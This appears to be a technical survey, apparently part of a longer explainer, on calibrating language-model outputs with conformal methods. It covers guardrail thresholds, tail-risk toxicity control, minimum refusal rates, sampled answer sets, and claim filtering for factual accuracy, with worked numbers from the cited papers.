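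This works because the procedure cannot certify any bad setting, meaning one whose true risk is above α, without first certifying the earliest bad setting in the order. The probability of certifying that setting is at most δ, no matter how many settings follow it. This holds for any order chosen in advance, although a poor order may end the testing early and leave good settings uncertified.

An efficient calibration procedure fails as often as its failure allowance, δ, permits. In one image-classification experiment in *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues set δ to 10% and applied a more general version of fixed-sequence testing to 1,000 random splits of the data. The selected settings exceeded the risk limits in 10% of the splits.

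Some filters produce no score. For example, a developer can instruct a general-purpose language model to act as a guardrail that replies only BLOCK or ALLOW, and can then adjust mainly the wording of the instruction. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines an automated search over instructions with a certificate on the resulting error rate. This search is harder than adjusting a threshold because instructions have no natural order from strict to lenient.

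### Controlling the worst answers

An average can hide severe harm. Suppose 90% of answers have a toxicity of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 10% have a toxicity of 0.6. The mean is 0.078. The 90th percentile is 0.02, and would stay there even if the worst answers scored 1. The average over the worst 10%, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 0.6.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a threshold to limit CVaR and similar measures. They sample several answers to each calibration prompt and obtain a human and a machine toxicity score for each answer. For a given threshold, the loss on a prompt is the worst human score among the answers whose machine score is below the threshold. Raising the threshold admits more answers, so it never lowers the loss. If no answer qualifies, the model declines to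 respond and the loss is zero.

Calibration estimates the CVaR of the worst 10% by averaging the largest tenth of the losses. It then adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the loosest threshold for which the total stays within the limit at that threshold and at every stricter one. The machine scores need not agree with the human scores, because only the human scores determine the loss.

In their experiment, Llama 2 7B generated 40 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts that can elicit toxic text. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. Because human ratings would have been expensive, they substituted scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

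The method kept the measured CVaR within limits ranging from 0.15 to 0.35, whether CVaR averaged the worst half, quarter or tenth of the losses. Two alternatives based on older statistical bounds also stayed within the limits, but they were more conservative and so needed more samples to find an acceptable answer. The number of samples needed also fell as the machine scores came closer to the simulated human ones.

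These results test the calibration, but not how well it works with real raters. The most efficient method also has weaker theoretical support. Chen and colleagues prove its 95% confidence level only in the limit of a large calibration set, whereas the two more conservative alternatives have guarantees for any sample size.

### How many requests must the system refuse?

Calibration cannot make the base model more accurate, so a strict limit on errors may force the system to refuse many requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Let μ be the base risk, meaning the average loss if the system answered every request, and suppose the average loss among answered requests must be at most α, with μ above α. If the system answers a share p of requests, these contribute at most αp to the base risk. The refused requests contribute at most 1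 − p, since no loss exceeds 1. Therefore:

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so the share refused satisfies:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In Kotte's tests, the largest model had a base risk of 24% when picking out the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. To meet a target of 10%, it must refuse at least 14/90 of the inputs, or 15.6%. If we count each answer as either right or wrong, 1,000 inputs produce 240 errors. In the best case, every refusal removes an error, so refusing 156 inputs leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, or just under 10%.

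A real score also rejects correct answers. The filter in the running example refuses 5.9% of requests and shows unsafe answers at a rate of 1 in 1,882. Achieving that rate requires refusing at least about 0.95% of requests, which are the 95 unsafe answers the filter catches in 10,000 requests. The other 495 refusals happen because the score is imperfect, and a better score could avoid some of them.

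The minimum refusal rate depends far more on the task than on the calibration method. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the base risk μ averaged 80% across five models, so a target α of 10% required refusing at least 78% of the questions. For extracting data into a fixed format, the base risk was 3%, already below the target, so the minimum was zero. If the loss is capped at some M below 1, the minimum rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because each refusal removes less loss.

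### Comparing bounds on 716 configurations

Kotte also compared three ways of certifying a threshold across 716 configurations, drawn from six open-weight models, eight datasets, six kinds of score, and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. All three methods used fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence. They differed only in the test they applied at each threshold, which was the Hoeffding bound, the empirical Bernstein bound or a betting test.

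The betting test starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each calibration answer in turn settles a bet that the risk is below α. With α = 10% and the largest bet allowed, each correct answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and each error multiplies it by 0.55. If the risk were exactly 10%, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the money would not grow on average. If the risk is 10% or more, the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 1 in 10, so reaching 10 units certifies the threshold at 90% confidence.

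The second column of this table shows how many calibration answers each test needs, according to Kotte's formulas, to certify a 10% target if all the answers are correct. The other columns show how many configurations each test certified.

| Test | Correct answers needed | Certified at targets of 5–20% (of 716) | Certified at a 30% target (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 | 42 |
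| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 | 35 |
| Betting | 49 | 80 | 41 |

The best test certified only 11% of configurations at the strict targets, mainly because the base risk was often above the target. At a 30% target, Hoeffding did slightly better than betting and clearly better than Bernstein. Losses vary more at higher error rates, so Bernstein loses its advantage, while its margin still includes a fixed term that Hoeffding's lacks. For yes-or-no losses, the exact binomial test would need only 22 correct answers in the case shown in the second column.

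No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of 261 Hoeffding certificates failed, as did one of 361 for Bernstein and one of 409 for betting. All three failures came from the same configuration on the same split. These tests drew calibration and test cases from the same dataset, and most certificates failed when Kotte transferred them to another dataset.

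A common alternative is to adjust a threshold on labelled data until the measured error rate looks acceptable, with no allowance for chance. Kotte tried this with three scores and a 10% target. The thresholds missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, although they refused about 85% of requests. The certified configurations had no violations and refused only 7.5%, but this comparison favors them because it leaves out the difficult settings that no test could certify. At 90% confidence, a certified threshold may also miss its target up to 10% of the time. But if its assumptions hold, certification guarantees this limit before deployment and on any task, whereas a tuned threshold could do much worse on the next task.

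### When the score is useless

The promised rate holds even if the score is random noise. Suppose the example assistant's filter gives random scores, and the developer calibrates it to a 5% miss rate. It then accepts 5% of all answers, safe or unsafe. Out of 10,000 requests, users see about 5 unsafe answers and 495 safe ones, and the other 9,500 requests are refused. The miss rate is 5%, as promised, but 1% of the answers shown are unsafe, the same as with no filter.

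A limit on the risk among answers shown is harder to meet. With an uninformative score, refusals are effectively random and leave that risk unchanged on average. Kotte notes that the only valid rule is then to refuse every request if the base risk is above the target. If the base risk is already below the target, the system can answer everything.

In practice, most scores rank outputs better than chance but not perfectly. Kotte measured how often a correct output scored higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The best general-purpose score, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer, reached 82% on trivia questions. A score based on the gap between the model's two most probable tokens reached 62% on the same questions and 49% on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

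## What is promised when the system returns a set of answers?

Standard conformal prediction scores every possible label to decide which ones to return. This works for an image classifier with a thousand labels, but no system can score every answer a language model might write. A question can also have many correct answers in free text, so a set that had to contain the reference answer word for word would fail whenever the model phrased it differently.

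*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers from the model instead of listing every possible answer, and calibrates the sampling procedure. The guarantee is only that the returned set will usually contain at least one acceptable answer. An answer is acceptable if it passes a separate check, such as a comparison with a reference answer.

### Draw, reject, stop

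The system builds the set for each prompt one draw at a time:

1. The base model generates an answer.
2. The system discards the answer if its quality score is below a threshold, λ₂. In the experiments, this score is the probability that the model assigned to the answer, adjusted for length.
3. The system also discards the answer if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above a second threshold, λ₁.
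4. Otherwise, the answer joins the set, and the system calculates a confidence score for the whole set. If this score reaches a third threshold, λ₃, the system returns the set. If not, it draws again, up to a fixed maximum number of draws.

The confidence score can be the number of answers drawn, the highest quality score in the set, or the sum of the quality scores. Raising λ₃ makes the system draw more answers. Stricter settings of λ₁ and λ₂ keep the set small, but they may discard the only acceptable answer.

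Because the thresholds interact, Quach and colleagues calibrate them together using Learn Then Test. They use one part of the calibration data to order promising combinations of thresholds and another for fixed-sequence testing. From the combinations that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and few unnecessary draws. If none passes, the system abstains on every prompt.

The guarantee has two levels:

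P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new prompts and the model's random draws, and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 30% and δ = 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 70% of new prompts will receive a set containing an acceptable answer. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across prompts rather than for each one. It also assumes independent prompts from one source. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones.

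### How many draws are enough?

Suppose each draw independently has a 30% chance of being acceptable, and the system keeps every answer. The chance that k draws are all unacceptable is 0.7^k, which is 5.8% for eight draws and 4.0% for nine. Keeping that chance at or below 5% therefore takes nine draws. If each draw has a chance p of being acceptable and the error target is ε, the number of draws required is ln(ε)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. With p still at 30%, a target of 0.1% would need only 20 draws.

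Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes low error rates much harder to reach. Suppose each draw has a 30% chance of success on nine-tenths of prompts, but the model never answers the other tenth acceptably. The error rate is 13.6% after nine draws and 10.1% after 20, and it can't fall below 10% however many draws are made.

If p(x) is the chance that a single draw succeeds on prompt x, the error rate after k draws is the average of (1 − p(x))^k over all prompts. This is the lowest error rate that a system limited to k draws can reach without abstaining, because discarding answers cannot add an acceptable one. To meet a lower target, the system must abstain on some prompts. More draws reduce the minimum error rate, but never below the share of prompts that the model cannot answer at all.

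### Tests on reports, summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with at most 20 draws per prompt:

| Task | Base model | What counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | A classifier gives the report the same 14 medical labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | A word-overlap score, ROUGE-L, of at least 0.35 against a human summary |
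| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | An exact match with a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles |

The experiments used a δ of 5%, and each was repeated 100 times. The average error rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a rule that drew a fixed number of answers. On the two tasks with longer texts, the fixed-number rule gave sets of competitive size. The base models are now old, so the set sizes are mainly of historical interest, but the guarantee applies to any model that can be sampled.

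The acceptance rules are a more lasting problem. In one example, the system returned three reports on the same X-ray. Only the third was acceptable under the rule, although Quach and colleagues point out that it placed scarring in the wrong lung. The 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. Word overlap can be just as misleading. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "Porto beat Bayern on Tuesday" shares three of its five words in order with "Bayern beat Porto on Tuesday", so it scores 0.6 and passes even though it names the wrong winner.

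Quach and colleagues prove that an imperfect rule still gives a valid guarantee if it errs only by rejecting acceptable answers. Exact matching on trivia questions comes close to meeting this condition, since it mostly errs by rejecting correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. The X-ray rule does not meet it, because it accepted a report with a medical error.

### Reducing the number of expert judgments

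An expert who judged all 20 draws for each of 600 calibration cases would make 12,000 judgments. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number by separating generation from filtering. Its system first draws a set of answers. One filter then removes near-duplicates, and another removes low-quality answers.

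The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the first set has one and each filter keeps one. The probability of success is therefore a product of three terms:

P(the first set has an acceptable answer) × P(the first filter keeps one, given that there was one) × P(the second filter keeps one, given that one remained)

Kladny and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate each step on a separate part of the data. For an overall error target of 30%, their main configuration allows the generation step to fail 24.8% of the time and each of the two filters 3.5%. The chance that all three steps succeed is then at least 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965, or 70%. At each step, the expert can stop judging a case after finding the first acceptable answer, because the threshold depends only on that answer's position.

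The comparison of the two methods used a 30% error target, 600 calibration cases and 300 repetitions. The fourth task was to restore a missing atom to a molecule.

| Task | Judgments per case, Quach and colleagues | Judgments per case, Kladny and colleagues | Average set size, Quach and colleagues | Average set size, Kladny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
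| Chest X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Molecules | 19.3 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

For the X-ray reports, this reduces 12,000 judgments to about 2,500. All the judgments in the experiment were automated, so the saving in experts' time is a projection. Calibration on this task also failed to produce usable thresholds in 20% of repetitions for the new method and 24% for the old one.

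Kladny and colleagues also relaxed the acceptance rule for X-ray reports. Only about 30% of the examples were acceptable when all 14 labels had to match, so they accepted reports whose labels agreed well enough on a combined measure of precision and recall. The 30% error target therefore allows more medical errors than the original rule would. Their guarantee is simpler, since it averages over calibration sets and has no separate confidence level. For a fair comparison, they chose settings for the older method that imply the same average guarantee.

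### Predicting the number of draws

Some prompts need one draw to produce an acceptable answer and others need 20, so a system could save computation by predicting the number in advance. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Generative Prediction Sets, which predicts an upper limit on the number of draws needed. Davidov and colleagues use a similar method to predict how many draws it takes to get an unsafe answer.

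A predictor uses only the prompt to estimate p, the chance that a single draw succeeds. The formula ln(α)/ln(1 − p), where α is the error target, converts this estimate into a number of draws. The developer then samples up to 25 answers to each calibration prompt and records the position of the first acceptable one, or 26 if there is none. Conformal prediction uses the amounts by which the predicted numbers fall short of the recorded ones to calculate a correction, which the system adds to every new prediction.

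For example, if the estimated success rate is 30% and the target is 5%, the system needs nine draws. If the correction is four, it draws 13 answers in one batch and returns them all except duplicates. An estimated success rate of 10% would require at least 29 draws, over the budget of 25, so the system abstains on that prompt.

This ability to abstain on selected prompts matters when the error target is close to the lowest rate the model can reach. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini found a correct answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time, so no method could get its error rate below about 15% with that budget without abstaining. For any given calibration set, the method of Quach and colleagues abstains on either all prompts or none. It abstained on every problem at targets below 20%, and abstention did not disappear until the target reached 25%.

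Generative Prediction Sets could still return some answers at a target of about 10%. On two mathematics datasets and one trivia dataset, it returned a set containing an acceptable answer for at least 45% of prompts. The predictor in these tests used internal activations from Phi-2, a smaller model, because GPT-4o mini's activations were not accessible. The method did worse on a programming dataset, which Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute to having only 150 examples to train the predictor.

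Every abstention counts as a success, as blocked actions do in *CORA*. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 45 receive a set with an acceptable answer, 10 receive a set without one, and the system abstains on the other 45. The system meets the 10% target, but 18% of the sets that users see (10 of 55) contain no acceptable answer.

SAFER, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also allows for questions that yield no acceptable answer within any sampling budget, and it calibrates when to abstain.

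### Images, dialogue and web agents

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond sets of text answers. The system generates a sequence of outputs and uses a single threshold to select from it. The selection may be a set, a shorter sequence or one item. An acceptability score, either yes-or-no or numeric, measures how good the selection is. Calibration works as in conformal risk control, but with a minimum average score, γ, instead of a limit on the average loss.

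The guarantee requires a weaker condition than conformal risk control does. Tightening the threshold may make some individual selections worse, as long as it does not lower acceptability on average, even after accounting for which threshold the calibration data produced.

In their test on trivia questions, this single threshold returned fewer answers than the three thresholds of Quach and colleagues for targets up to 84%. From 85% upwards, no finite threshold was strict enough, so the new method's sets became as large as possible. The comparison may favour the new method, because its guarantee, like that of Kladny and colleagues, has no separate confidence level.

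In the image experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tried to avoid reproducing pictures from the training data. They started with prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1.5 produce near-copies of such pictures. A language model changed each prompt a little more at every step, and the system selected the first image whose memorisation score was low enough. Ten people judged whether each image was a copy. The guarantee is that, on average, at least a share γ of the judges will decide that the selected image is not a copy.

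The experiment used only 26 images for calibration and 26 for testing. With this calibration set and a maximum score of 1, the method cannot support a target above 26/27, or 96.3%. The experiment also assumes the weaker condition, which may not hold because changing more of a prompt could sometimes bring the image closer to the original. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not prove the condition holds.

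In the dialogue experiment, a chatbot asks clarifying questions until a language model rates the user's request as clear enough. The guarantee covers the probability that the final request is unambiguous, not the chatbot's answer.

A further experiment tested an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The agent succeeded on about 60% of tasks in a single attempt. The system could guarantee at least one success in more than 65% of cases using fewer than two attempts on average, and in nearly 80% with more attempts. Another language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

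### One acceptable answer is not a safe set

A set that contains an acceptable answer can also contain harmful ones, and returning more unfiltered draws raises the chance of both. Suppose each independent draw from the assistant in the running example has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the assistant returns every draw. Going from one draw to two cuts the chance of having no safe answer from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance of having at least one unsafe answer from 1% to about 2%. With 20 draws, the set almost certainly contains a safe answer, but there is an 18% chance that it also contains an unsafe one.

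A promise that the set contains at least one acceptable answer does not protect against deliberate misuse. If someone asks how to make a weapon, a set of nine refusals and one working recipe satisfies the promise, but the person can still use the recipe.

The value of the set to an honest user depends on whether they can recognise the acceptable answer. A radiologist could choose the best of seven draft reports, although checking them all might take longer than writing a new one. A user who does not know the answer may also be unable to tell when the whole set is wrong. In one example from Kladny and colleagues, the trivia question was which cat food "cats ask for" by name. With an error target of 20%, their system returned five brands, all incorrect.

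A system that acts on its own has to choose one answer from the set. If only one of seven answers is acceptable, a random choice is right one time in seven. The system usually cannot use the rule from calibration to choose, because that rule compares answers with a reference that does not exist for new prompts. Programming is an exception when the developer has tests that the system can run on each new program, because the system can then select a program that passes.

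Agents add another difficulty, because a failed attempt may already have had consequences, such as a hotel booking for the wrong dates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. Their image experiment comes closer to what an autonomous system needs, because its guarantee applies to the single image the system selects.

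## Can one long answer be held to a promised error rate?

A long answer makes many claims, and any of them could be wrong. If a biography contains 30 claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the biography has only a 74% chance of containing no errors. Even a perfect filter that accepts or rejects whole answers would have to reject about a quarter of these biographies, usually because of one false claim.

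### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method called claim filtering. A language model writes an answer and splits it into short claims. The system gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those that score too low, and the model merges the rest back into prose. The promise is that the remaining text contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

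Suppose reviewers have marked every claim in 99 answers as true or false. To set the threshold, the developer records the score of each answer's highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true. For α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers. If a new answer is exchangeable with the old ones, then with probability at least 90%, all its false claims score at or below the threshold and the filter deletes them.

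If the threshold comes out at 0.60, a five-claim answer about Marie Curie might fare as follows:

| Claim | True? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Yes | 0.98 | Kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | Yes | 0.95 | Kept |
| She discovered polonium with her husband | Yes | 0.90 | Kept |
| She had two daughters | Yes | 0.55 | Deleted |
| She moved to Paris in 1889 | No (1891) | 0.50 | Deleted |

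The filter removed the false date, but it also removed one true claim. If the false date had scored 0.70, the filter would have kept it and the whole answer would have counted as a failure. The guarantee allows such failures in up to 10% of new answers.

The scores determine how much true text the filter deletes. The best practical score in the tests came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how often each claim reappeared, since invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next.

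Mohri and Hashimoto hand-checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Only about 25% of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 75%, and removed a quarter of the claims. On competition mathematics problems, it produced a similar gain while removing only a tenth of the claims.

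In one of those problems, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i. The filter deleted that step and the wrong total, which left the user to evaluate the middle term of i + i⁻²⁵ + i. For one little-known athlete, the filter deleted the whole answer, and the system suggested a search engine instead.

The guarantee covers the list of claims, and it carries over to the prose only if the merging step neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list next to the text so that they can compare the two. A harder problem is that deleting a true claim can make the rest misleading. For example, the filter might keep a recommendation to take ibuprofen but delete the warning against taking it with blood thinners. The answer would still count as a success because every remaining claim would be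 true.

### A different threshold for each topic

Claim filtering gives a marginal guarantee, and Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the error rate for one subject or user may be far from the target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) measured this in biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everyone, the filtered biographies had higher error rates for people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages.

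One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group of prompts. This divides the labelled data into small portions, and it does not work directly for overlapping groups or for a continuous quantity such as page views. Cherian and colleagues instead use quantile regression, which predicts the value that a stated share of cases will fall below. From features of the prompt and answer, it predicts a threshold strict enough for 90% of similar cases. The fit also includes the new case, with trial values in place of its unknown score, so that exchangeability still applies. For every group G on a list chosen in advance:

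P(the filtered answer is acceptable | the prompt is in G) = 1 − α

In the biography test, this held the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about famous people than about obscure ones. However, an answer counted as acceptable if it had at most three false claims. When Cherian and colleagues required zero false claims while still trying to keep most of the text, they could seldom promise more than a 50% probability of meeting that requirement.

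The guarantee also covers only the listed groups, and finer groups need more data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper with a similar aim, uses 300 long answers in each of eight categories, three times as many as the dataset it builds on, because it must divide them among training, calibration and testing.

A strict guarantee can require deleting most of an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a four-sentence answer when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, and a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of it. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the guarantee level vary from prompt to prompt. At 63%, the system could keep almost the whole answer.

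They first use part of the data to learn a rule that predicts, for each prompt, the highest level that would still preserve at least 70% of the claims. They then calibrate the levels on the rest of the data, so that among answers given a level of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% should be free of false claims. On medical questions, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether each claim was true, by checking it against a reference answer. The rule also never set a level below 50%, so it could not always preserve 70% of the claims.

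A better score improves this trade-off without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores and chose the weights to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a fixed level of 90%.

Whether a level of 63% is useful depends on what the reader will do with the answer. It may be enough for someone who plans to ask a doctor anyway, but it is too low for someone about to measure out a child's medicine. The same method could set stricter levels for high-stakes prompts, as Cherian and colleagues point out, but the system would then delete more of the answers to those prompts.

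### Keeping the steps that later steps need

Claim filtering judges each claim separately, so it works better for a biography than for a proof. In one example, a model had to find two unknown coordinates of points on a straight line. The filter deleted the second step, which gave one of two expressions for the slope. It kept the third step, which began "Setting these equal". That step was true, but the reader could no longer tell where it came from.

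Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a stricter standard, under which a sequence of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. They leave the meaning of "deduced" to the annotators, because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

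Their system asks GPT-4o to draw a graph of the answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. It then removes every claim whose risk score is above the threshold, along with every claim that relies on a removed one. Suppose step 2 has a risk score of 0.4, and step 3, which relies on it, has a score of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, the system removes step 2 for its score and step 3 because it relies on step 2, even though step 3 would pass by itself. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps both.

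For each calibration answer, the developer finds the strictest threshold at which the remaining claims fail the standard. The developer then ranks these thresholds to choose one that keeps a new answer coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, a later paper on scientific text, objects that this method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. The objection applies to only part of the result. The proof that the error rate stays below α needs exchangeability but not an accurate graph, provided that annotators judge the filtered answers directly. The companion result, which limits how far the system can overshoot its target by deleting too much, does need an accurate graph. Accuracy also matters if annotators save time by labelling single claims and using the graph to work out which combinations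 are coherent.

GPT-4o's graphs were good enough on the mathematics problems. All of the first ten that Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked met their definition, compared with four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o had more difficulty with long solutions, and its graphs of biographies were nonsensical because the facts in them have no natural order of dependence.

On the mathematics problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, the graph method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. Ordinary claim filtering missed its targets under this stricter standard. A simpler fix, running the ordinary filter and then deleting any claim whose support had been removed, produced coherent answers but overshot the target, so it deleted more text than necessary.

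Coherent fragments were also better starting points for a second attempt. GPT-4's original error rate on these problems was 28%. The rate fell to 10% when it completed solutions filtered along the graph at α = 5%, but only to 26% when it completed the output of the ordinary filter. The completed solutions contain new claims, so the original guarantee no longer covers them.

Filtering with the graph can keep a recommendation but remove the warning that follows it, because the recommendation doesn't logically depend on the warning. A coherent answer can also stop before reaching a final answer. At α = 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary claim filtering.

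### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the answers intact and changes how often the system gives each one. Another model scores each claim between 0 and 1, assuming the claims before it are correct. The answer's score is the product of its claim scores. Five claims that each score 0.95 give an answer score of 0.77, and 20 give 0.36, so longer answers need higher claim scores to pass.

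If every claim score were an accurate probability, their product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct, and a threshold of 1 − α would be enough. Real scores are not that accurate, so Emmenegger and colleagues calibrate the threshold, τ. The system then samples from the base model's distribution restricted to answers that score at least τ, which keep their relative probabilities.

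On some prompts, the base model may almost never write an answer that passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore mix in a fixed refusal with probability β, set to 10% in their main experiments. The refusal always passes and always counts as correct. If the share of the model's answers that pass is A, the probability of refusing is:

β / (β + (1 − β)A)

With β = 10%, the system refuses 10% of the time when every answer passes, 18% when half pass, 69% when one in 20 passes, and 100% when none pass.

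Changing τ changes the distribution, but reweighting lets the developer calibrate without drawing and labeling new answers for every candidate threshold. The developer draws 20 answers to each calibration prompt from the base model and labels them once. Each stored answer starts with a weight of 4.5% (90% divided by 20), and the refusal has 10%. Suppose four answers pass a given threshold. The remaining weight is 4 × 4.5% + 10% = 28%, and dividing by this total makes the weights add up to 100% again. Each remaining answer then has a probability of about 16%, and the refusal has 36%. If two of the four answers are wrong, the risk on this prompt is 32%.

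This risk does not always fall as the threshold increases. If a slightly higher threshold removes the two correct answers and leaves the two wrong ones, the risk rises to 9/19, or 47%. A still higher threshold removes the wrong answers too, and the risk drops to zero.

Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace the risk at each threshold with the largest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. In the example, the looser threshold's risk now counts as 47% instead of 32%. The developer averages these adjusted risks over the calibration prompts, adding a risk of 1 for the new prompt, and picks the loosest threshold that keeps the average within α. The adjustment could make the method too cautious, but in the experiments the measured risk stayed close to the target.

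### Twenty stored answers and the true distribution

The finite-sample guarantee applies to a system that treats each new prompt the same way as the calibration prompts. The system draws 20 answers, discards those below the threshold, and chooses at random among the remaining answers and the refusal, using the weights described above. The expected risk is then at most α, however few answers the system draws per prompt, as long as the number is the same in calibration and in use.

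A developer might prefer to draw one answer at a time until one passes, with a 10% chance of refusing at each draw. This method samples from the model's true restricted distribution, but its guarantee is only asymptotic. The upper bound on its risk approaches α as the number of stored answers per calibration prompt grows, though the proof doesn't establish how close the bound is to α with 20 stored answers.

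The difference comes from answers too rare to appear in most sets of 20. Suppose that on some prompt, 1% of the model's answers are wrong but pass the threshold, and no correct answer passes. A set of 20 contains no passing answer 82% of the time, and the system then refuses. Averaged over all sets of 20, the risk is 5.9%. A system that keeps drawing until something passes has a risk of 0.9/(10 + 0.9), or 8.3%. If β is 1% instead of 10%, the two risks become 15% and 50%, because the system has many more chances to find a wrong answer before it refuses.

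Emmenegger and colleagues tested this with up to 50 draws per prompt. If no draw passed, they counted the result first as a wrong answer and then as a refusal. When they counted it as a wrong answer, the system missed its strictest targets at small β but met them at β = 10% and 20%. When they counted it as a refusal, the system met its targets at every β they tried.

### More complete answers and more refusals

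The main experiment used 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them. Emmenegger and colleagues compared their sampler with their own version of claim filtering, which treats each sentence as a claim and does not rewrite the result. Both methods met their targets.

On mathematics problems, claim filtering left many solutions without a correct final answer once the target reached 60%. The new sampler lost fewer complete solutions, and when it answered, the share of complete solutions rose as the target became stricter. Emmenegger and colleagues did not test the graph method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, which would have been a stronger baseline on these problems.

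Results on the biographies were more mixed. At strict targets, GPT-5.4 rated the new sampler's biographies as more complete and helpful than those from claim filtering, but only when refusals were excluded. Claim filtering did better when they were included. Even excluding refusals, the sampler had a slightly smaller share of wholly factual biographies than claim filtering did.

When the subject is an obscure person, claim filtering can reduce a doubtful biography to a sentence or two, such as the person's nationality and profession. The sampler can only choose among the answers the model wrote, so if all 20 contain mistakes, it must either refuse or give an answer that contains one. The sampler also needs more labels, because 20 answers for each of 632 calibration biographies make 12,640 texts to check, compared with 632 for claim filtering.

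### How refusals count towards the promise

Both methods can meet the same target with different error rates among the answers they give, because both count a refusal as correct. If a system answers a share a of prompts, and a share s of those answers are wholly factual, its measured factuality is:

(1 − a) + a·s

A 90% target allows up to ten errors per 100 prompts, even if the system leaves some prompts unanswered. If one system answers 90 of 100 prompts and gets 80 right, while another answers 60 and gets 50 right, both meet the target with ten errors each. But 89% of the first system's answers are wholly factual, compared with 83% of the second's. In general, if a system answers a fraction a of prompts, limiting errors to a fraction α of all prompts allows an error rate of up to α/a among the answers given.

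*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 test of claim filtering, shows how large this gap can become. The system looked up documents in several steps before GPT-4o mini answered. With a 95% target, the filter reached 97.2% on one set of questions and 96.4% on another, but it deleted every claim in about 90% of the answers. By the formula above, only about 74% and 63% of the answers with any text left were fully supported.

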